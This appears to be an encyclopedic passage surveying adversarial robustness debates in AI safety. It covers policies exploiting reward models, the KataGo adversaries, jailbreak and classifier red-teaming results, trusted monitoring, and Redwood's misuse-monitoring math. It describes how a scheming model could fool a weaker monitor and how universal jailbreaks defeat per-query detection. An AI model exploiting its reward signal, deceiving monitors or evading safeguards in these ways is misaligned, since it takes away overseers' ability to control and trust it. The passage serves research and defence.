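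In discussing general systems, the essay cites the failures that remained in Redwood's classifier and evidence that robustness reduces accuracy. A leading defence for image classifiers in 2022 scored 84% on unaltered photographs, a level that undefended models had reached four years earlier. If this "robustness tax" persists, the most capable systems at any time may be among the more vulnerable. The essay acknowledges that the evidence is inconclusive, since most of it comes from settings very different from those that matter for alignment.

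The essay largely accepts that exploitable systems are incompetent. It does not expect an exploited system to cause a catastrophe directly, and it grants that such weaknesses are a reason to expect transformative AI (AI powerful enough to reshape society) to take longer. Its main concern is that one model's incompetence can make another model misaligned.

Most alignment methods use "helper" systems to train or check the main system, which acts in the world. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for instance, the helper is a reward model that predicts human judgements. It scores the main system's outputs, and training adjusts the main system to raise the score. If the reward model overrates some kind of bad output, training pushes the main system towards producing it, much as the search in Christiano's example exploits errors in predicted preferences.

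In this argument, the attacker is the training process, which does not need to be sophisticated. In the Go experiments, an adversary started from random parameters and began to win decisively after as little as 0.3% of KataGo's training time, or 6% once KataGo had a defence. Language researchers had already seen reward models give high scores to gibberish, even after repeated updates with new human judgements.

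The essay rates alignment methods by how able the main system would be to exploit its helper, and how strongly training or its own aims would push it to do so. The ratings are subjective:

| Method | Ability to exploit | Incentive to exploit | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI helps humans judge AI | Medium | High | High |
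| Imitation of human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Amplification based on imitation | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Imitation is safer because the main system only has to match a fixed set of examples, but this limits it to roughly human performance. Amplification gives the model a reason to avoid asking its copies questions that would make them fail. It is still risky because the copies share weaknesses, and one bad answer can spread to every answer that depends on it. Auditing tools do not normally supply a training signal, but a developer who changes the training and audits again after every failed audit gives the main system many chances to pass by luck or deception.

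### When robustness might arrive

The essay counts robustness as solved once nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. This definition allows lesser failures, such as an attacker tricking a system into giving up 10% more in a trade. The essay estimates a 20% chance that robustness will be solved before transformative AI, a 45% chance that it will be solved afterward, and a 35% chance that it will never be solved. One reader objected that the definition blurs "cannot" and "will not", because an AI that had taken over the world would no longer face anyone able to exploit it.

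An early solution would be best, and a late or gradual one might leave a period in which humans have to catch exploits by hand. A solution may come only after transformative AI, because of the money and automated research that such AI brings. The essay compares this with cryptography, where codebreakers beat codemakers for decades until ciphers appeared that withstood sustained attack. But developers would then have to use helpers that were still exploitable to align the first transformative systems. They could shield a system from outsiders by cutting it off from the internet, but they couldn't isolate a helper from the system it trains, because the two have to interact.

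If nobody solves the problem, even a well-intentioned AI could be tricked into acting against people's interests. The essay outlines scenarios in which rival systems deter one another, agree not to attack, or give way to one strong enough to defend itself. It describes deterrence as unstable because cyberattacks are hard to trace and many actors can launch them.

### Designing for helpers that fail

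FAR.AI preferred developing "fault-tolerant" alignment methods, which still work when some models are exploitable, over making the models robust. Robustness research was already crowded and had made only modest progress, while few people were working on fault tolerance. The essay compares robustness work to fixing security holes in a program, and fault tolerance to limiting what the program can do once someone breaks in.

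Developers could keep auditing tools away from the main system and use several unrelated tools, so that one might detect a problem when others fail. Averaging many similar models would not be enough, because an input that fools one often fools the rest.

A reward model cannot be isolated in this way, but developers can limit how hard training pushes against it. A common method starts from a model π₀ that imitates human text and trains a new model π to maximise

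E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r is the reward model's score, KL measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Alternatively, developers can draw N answers from the imitating model and keep the one with the highest score. If one answer in a million would exploit the reward model, a set of 100 answers will include such an exploit only about once in 10,000 tries. Unrestricted reinforcement learning could make the same exploit the model's usual answer. However, large values of N take a lot of compute.

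The essay also suggests periodically resetting the main system to an earlier version and retraining it with the corrected helper. The helper then only has to avoid being exploited in the same way repeatedly.

### Does human feedback repair the reward model?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research disputed the claim that RLHF needs robust helper models. He argued that if the main system learns to exploit the reward model, humans will see the exploits in the outputs they review, and their corrections will repair the reward model. The reward model only has to be right about the kind of outputs the main system currently produces, not every possible input, and each round of feedback makes a little more training safe. On this view, a weak reward model reduces only sample efficiency, so developers need more human judgements to reach the same result. Greenblatt expected scale and commercial pressure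 to keep improving sample efficiency. The humans must still not be fooled, but he regarded that as a different problem.

Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, agreed up to a point but thought the extra work could be enormous. The number of corrections might grow linearly if the reward model generalises well from each one, but exponentially if humans have to correct most exploits one by one. In that second case, developers might as well drop the reward model and have humans score the main system directly. Explicit adversarial training had left models vulnerable, and Gleave saw no reason why the accidental adversarial training in RLHF would do better.

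He also thought RLHF's record so far might be misleading. RLHF may work well because it mostly brings out abilities a model already has. Teaching a model to far outperform humans could take much more training, and exploits might then appear faster than humans could review them. Greenblatt doubted that models would need so many new abilities, and replied that developers could keep collecting feedback throughout training. He expected an exploited reward model to make the system somewhat less useful, early enough for companies to notice and fix the problem, and did not see how it would lead to an AI takeover.

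Gleave's central worry was that once training has rewarded bad behaviour, even briefly, part of the model may be working against its developers' interests. Later corrections might remove that part, or they might train it to hide better. Adversarial training later taught the "Sleeper Agents" models to hide their bad behaviour better, but that behaviour did not come from a briefly exploited reward model.

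The nine rounds of Go training offer some evidence on the dispute over the resources needed for repair, since they too alternated between exploitation and repair. KataGo usually learned to beat its latest adversary more than 95% of the time, which is the local robustness that Greenblatt thinks is enough. Finding the attacks also took 18 times as much compute as defending against them. But the repairs did not generalise well, as Gleave feared, and further training kept producing adversaries that could beat KataGo. Losses in Go can also be detected automatically, whereas human reviewers may miss a subtle exploit.

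Gleave conceded that human feedback makes RLHF fail more gracefully than training on a fixed set of judgements. He said he largely considered robustness "an intractable problem to solve", though worth improving at the margin. He was most excited by ways to make systems that don't need it.

Greenblatt also pointed out that vulnerability can be useful. If an AI had secretly broken into a server, investigators might trick it into revealing the break-in. Gleave agreed that weaknesses in the main system, unlike those in helper systems, can be desirable. But he thought the opportunity to use them might be short, because a sufficiently capable AI could make itself robust. Greenblatt still guessed that solving robustness would do more good than harm.

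### Do larger models favour the defender?

The 2023 essay called for scaling laws that would show whether robustness improves more slowly than capability as models grow. FAR.AI later ran a large study of a related question, how attack and defence compare as both get more compute. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested models from 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters, mostly on classification tasks such as spam detection. Their attacks added a short string of text to each input.

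Size alone did not reliably make models harder to fool. On film reviews, one attack fooled the smallest model almost every time and a 12-billion-parameter model less than 20% of the time. But on spam, one model was easier to fool than another that was less than a fiftieth of its size.

Adversarial training helped at every model size, and on several tasks five rounds cut the attacker's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust, but they used more compute overall because each round required more. This supports Greenblatt's expectation about sample efficiency, though the study did not train any system against a reward model.

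To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues measured how much compute an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time on the spam task. Roughly, the attacker's compute A grows with the defender's training compute D as

A ∝ D^s

If s is 1, doubling the defender's compute forces the attacker to double theirs too. The measured s was below 1 at every model size, so attackers had the advantage. With s = 0.5, for example, the defender would have to use four times as much compute to make the attacker use twice as much.

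The gap narrowed as models grew, because a given amount of defence forced attackers to use relatively more compute. If the trend continues, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it. This extrapolates from one defence and mostly simple tasks, and defenders did worse against kinds of attack that the training had not included. Larger models kept most of their robustness when the attacker moved the added text from the end of the input to slightly earlier, but no model reliably did when the attacker moved it to the beginning.

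Howe and colleagues now recommend judging a defence by how it scales. A model that withstands the best current attacks may still fail if attackers can run them for longer.

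## Whether robustness work serves safety, misuse prevention or capabilities

People debating the value of robustness research often conflate three questions: whether it reduces the risk from misaligned AI, whether it stops people from misusing AI, and whether ordinary progress would make models robust anyway.

### Monitors that an AI might attack

Dan Hendrycks of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and Thomas Woodside made a broad case for robustness in *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* (2022). They argued, much as FAR.AI does, that an AI system pursuing a goal encoded in another model may learn to exploit that model's errors. They also expected people to use AI to watch for destructive behaviour, and wrote that these monitors would have to withstand adversaries.

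They rated adversarial robustness as highly important and moderately tractable, but not neglected, since many academics already worked on it. However, few of those academics could afford to study large models, and few studied attacks that weren't specified in advance. One objection they listed was that two intelligent systems might collude, in which case making one robust against the other would not help.

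Buck Shlegeris later argued that robustness matters in high-stakes settings, but he agreed with Greenblatt that it matters little in low-stakes ones. He therefore rejected FAR.AI's argument about exploitable helpers. His main high-stakes example was "trusted monitoring", in which a weaker model that the developers trust reviews the actions of a stronger model that they don't. A stronger model that secretly pursues its own aims could cause a catastrophe by tricking the monitor into approving a single action.

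Shlegeris lists two other uses for robustness research: protecting models from human attackers, and training models not to take catastrophic actions themselves. During Redwood's injury project he was mostly thinking of the second, and he is unsure it would work on a scheming model. Human users can usually try again after a failed attack, but he points out that a scheming model may get very few chances to fool its monitor, because a company that notices an attempt can shut the model down.

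A co-author of *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* replied that the post had already made the point about monitors. Shlegeris read the passage as another version of FAR.AI's argument, but a different participant noted that it presents monitoring as a separate reason. The co-author had become more optimistic about tractability, saying that progress on images was still extremely slow but that robustness now looked much more achievable for language models.

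### Misuse by people

Aidan O'Gara focused instead on misuse in *Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2023), arguing that AI may soon help people carry out cyberattacks, mass manipulation or biological attacks. Companies train their models to refuse such requests, but prompts called "jailbreaks" can get the models to comply anyway. In 2023, one set of automated attacks succeeded against GPT-4 in 46.9% of attempts and against Anthropic's Claude 2 in only 2.1%. A different attack succeeded against Claude 2 in 61% of attempts, so resistance to one method was weak evidence of resistance to another.

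This argument works even if AI systems never have aims of their own. It assumes that closed models, which companies run on their own servers, will be more dangerous than open ones, and that malicious people will be able to use them. The first assumption matters because anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it to comply with harmful requests, however well it resists jailbreaks. O'Gara did not think a defence had to be perfect, since many attackers lack the skill or money to find a new jailbreak. He suggested that robustness should make up no more than 5% or 10% of safety-focused research.

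A Redwood researcher agreed with most of this but thought companies could prevent catastrophic misuse with models no more robust than Claude 2. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* expands on this argument. It assumes that would-be bioterrorists need long-running advice, probably hundreds of answers. A company could leave biology out of its main model's training data and offer a separate biology model only to users who prove their identity. Several different AI monitors would score each exchange, and people would read the most suspicious exchanges. The company would ban offenders and report them to the authorities. Users would not learn that they had raised suspicion until it was too late, so they could not practise against the monitors.

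If the monitors catch each dangerous query with probability q, the chance of catching a user at least once in n queries is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If the company has a 5% chance of catching each harmful query and a user makes 100 of them, it catches the user 99.4% of the time. The researcher thought this possible even if people read only one in every thousand harmless queries.

The calculation treats each query as a separate chance to catch the user. A "universal" jailbreak, which works on most of the dangerous questions in a field, would undermine this calculation. If such a jailbreak cut q to 0.1%, the company would catch the same user less than 10% of the time. Users who need fewer answers are also harder to catch. At q = 5%, someone who needs only ten answers escapes about 60% of the time.

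O'Gara answered that the plan still relies on automated monitors, and that weaker monitors leave more for people to read. Having people read every query from a $20-a-month ChatGPT subscriber would cost an estimated $6.25 to $18.75 a month, depending on wages. O'Gara accepted that existing models could probably reach the 5% detection rate but expected attacks to improve, and noted that nobody had publicly built or tested such a system. By the end, the two disagreed more about how much robustness a company needs than about whether it helps.

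The Redwood researcher also doubted that preventing misuse was the best focus for many people trying to do good. Large-scale cybercrime or manipulation would take a huge number of queries, so society would probably notice it before the damage became extreme and could then restrict access to the models.

### Is it capabilities work?

Alex Ray, another participant in the forum debates, called adversarial training "foremost a capabilities booster". Developers notice errors and train them away, which makes the model better at its job. Redwood's classifier is an example, since many of its errors were failures of capability. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, FAR.AI conceded that the easiest way to make models robust may be to make them more capable. It advised researchers to target the gap between average and worst-case performance.

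Suppose a model answers 80% of ordinary questions and 30% of adversarial ones correctly. A general improvement to 90% and 40% leaves the gap between the two scores at 50 points, while raising only the adversarial score to 40% narrows it to 40 points. Making the model worse at ordinary questions would also narrow the gap, so the gap means little unless researchers also report both scores.

Hendrycks and Woodside observed that almost no robustness method for images improved ordinary accuracy, and that adversarial training greatly reduced it. This "robustness tax" counts against Ray's charge that robustness work advances capabilities. In text, training against automated attacks added little general ability, but training on adversarial examples written by people did seem to add some. The charge therefore applies more strongly to human-written examples like those Redwood collected than to most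 academic work on images.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied the reverse effect, asking whether more capable models are automatically safer. They combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a capability score for each of 26 chat models, then correlated the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to be less safe. For image models, they used ordinary accuracy as the capability score.

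| Robustness test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Language questions that people wrote to fool older models (ANLI) | 81.5% |
| Standard language tasks with altered wording (AdvGLUE) | 65.5% |
| The same kind of tasks with stronger alterations (AdvGLUE++) | 45.8% |
| Jailbreaks that people wrote | −31.4% |
| Jailbreaks that another language model wrote | −42.8% |
| Jailbreaks from a gradient-based search | −28.4% |
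| Natural photographs that are hard to classify (ImageNet-A) | 97.9% |
| Photographs with small computed changes | −41.8% |

Capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the older language tests and the hard photographs mostly measured capability. The correlation for the unaltered tasks in AdvGLUE was already 61.7%, so the altered wording made almost no difference to it. More capable models were no better at resisting jailbreaks or small computed changes to their inputs, and if anything did slightly worse.

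These figures contradict the view that ordinary progress will solve robustness, at least for the models of 2024. They are less relevant to Ray's charge, because comparing finished models cannot show whether robustness research made any of them more capable.

Newer measurements are less clear. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared resistance to jailbreaks with scores on two knowledge tests. The correlation was 0.08 across 21 models from 2024 and 2025, and 0.34 in an expanded set of 41 models. The higher figure might reflect a change in newer models, but the difference could be due to chance. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which describes a public competition to attack AI agents, also found little or no consistent link between capability and robustness.

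A model's resistance to jailbreaks seems to depend more on its developer than on its capability. Wang, Han and colleagues found that resistance varied widely by developer among models with similar knowledge scores. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), jailbreaks almost never worked on Anthropic's Claude models but succeeded 45% of the time against DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a capable Chinese model. The most likely explanation is that some developers put more work into safeguards, though neither comparison can prove it.

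### The record of academic defences

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has broken many published defences, presented his field's history to alignment researchers as a warning. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he said that researchers had written over 9,000 papers on adversarial examples in ten years and made very limited progress. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories, the best defences had improved steadily until about 2020 and hardly at all since. One defence from a leading security conference classified 92% of ordinary images correctly, but when Carlini changed one character in its authors' test code, its accuracy under attack fell to 5%.

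Defences for image classifiers were easy to check because the goal was clear and the method that trains a classifier can also search for its errors. Carlini said he could judge a new one in two days. For language models, nobody can write a formula for whether an answer is harmful, and automated search works less well on words than on pixels. Carlini allowed that text might be easier to defend because it has far fewer possible inputs than images, but he doubted that anyone could tell whether a defence had worked. He advised alignment researchers to choose problems they could solve without also solving adversarial examples, which is close to FAR.AI's case for fault tolerance.

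Ray recalled rooms full of conference posters on tiny changes to images. Nearly all claimed to help safety or alignment, and Ray thought that "basically all of them were basically wrong". Ray also guessed that adversarial training removes some weaknesses while adding others. Redwood's classifier showed little sign of this, but the image results and FAR.AI's results both match Ray's broader point that defences against one kind of attack often fail against another.

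Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, feared that research on language models would repeat the cycle of promising defences and later refutations. A typical study collects many kinds of harmful request, attacks a company's proprietary model, and uses another language model to judge the answers. The result can change if either model changes. Automated attacks are also less effective than attacks by skilled people, so testing with them makes defences look better than they are.

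Schwinn and colleagues wanted researchers to split off smaller problems with clear answers. For example, researchers could train an open model to withhold a secret key unless it receives a certain hidden input, then measure how well an attack recovers the key. A successful input is known to exist, and anyone can check whether the attack has found it. The paper also raises the objection that simple tests may miss the weaknesses of real systems, which combine several safeguards. It acknowledges that separate classifiers, which screen a language model's inputs and outputs, had already produced strong results. Nothing similar had worked for images, because an image classifier's output is only a label and cannot look harmful.

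### Safeguards in use

Anthropic built the best-documented classifiers of this kind. Its researchers write a "constitution", a list of rules about what the model may and may not discuss, and use a language model to generate many example conversations from it. They train the classifiers on these examples to block dangerous exchanges, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

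Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 people spent over 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. The prototype used too much compute and refused too many harmless requests, so the team built a lighter version. On 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks, this version cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%.

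Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system for a week, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. The system held for five days, but by the end four participants had obtained answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The contest was easier than a real attack because participants got feedback from an automatic grader and Anthropic did not update the classifiers.

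Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a successor to the company's earlier classifiers that screens every exchange with a lightweight check of the model's internal activations and passes only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The paper reports that the system adds about 1% to computation and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests. In 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found no universal jailbreak and one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

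*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares this with 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older design. At that rate, testers would have found between three and four in 198,000 attempts. They would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance, so the gain in robustness is less certain than the savings. The paper also reports that experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

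In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, a study from Anthropic, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that the strongest known attack now evades deployed classifiers almost every time. The "jailbreak tax", the loss of ability that jailbreaking causes in a model, previously gave companies some protection. For example, two attacks on the older classifiers cut Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%. Across 28 jailbreaks, Zhu and colleagues found that the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its performance, but the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7%. The strongest attack caused almost no loss. Zhu and colleagues advise companies not to count on the jailbreak tax when arguing that a model is safe.

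Other companies' safeguards may also be weaker than their test scores suggest. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), a study of ten models that screen for harmful requests, reports a 57-percentage-point drop in accuracy between public test prompts and new ones.

These systems still do much better than one would have expected from the history of image defences. Finding a universal jailbreak took skilled people many hours, and a company that watches its traffic can respond when someone succeeds. That supports Redwood's view that monitoring can make misuse difficult without a perfectly robust model. But the 99.4% calculation fails if an attack reliably evades the classifiers, so O'Gara's argument for making monitors more robust still applies.

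### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Another way to limit misuse is to keep a model from learning dangerous skills. This could also protect open models, which classifiers and Redwood's monitoring plan cannot do. O'Gara thought it should be standard practice, but warned that a model might work out some dangerous knowledge from harmless sources such as biology textbooks. The Redwood researcher thought a company could fairly easily leave biology out of training, but that its main model could probably still help with cybercrime.
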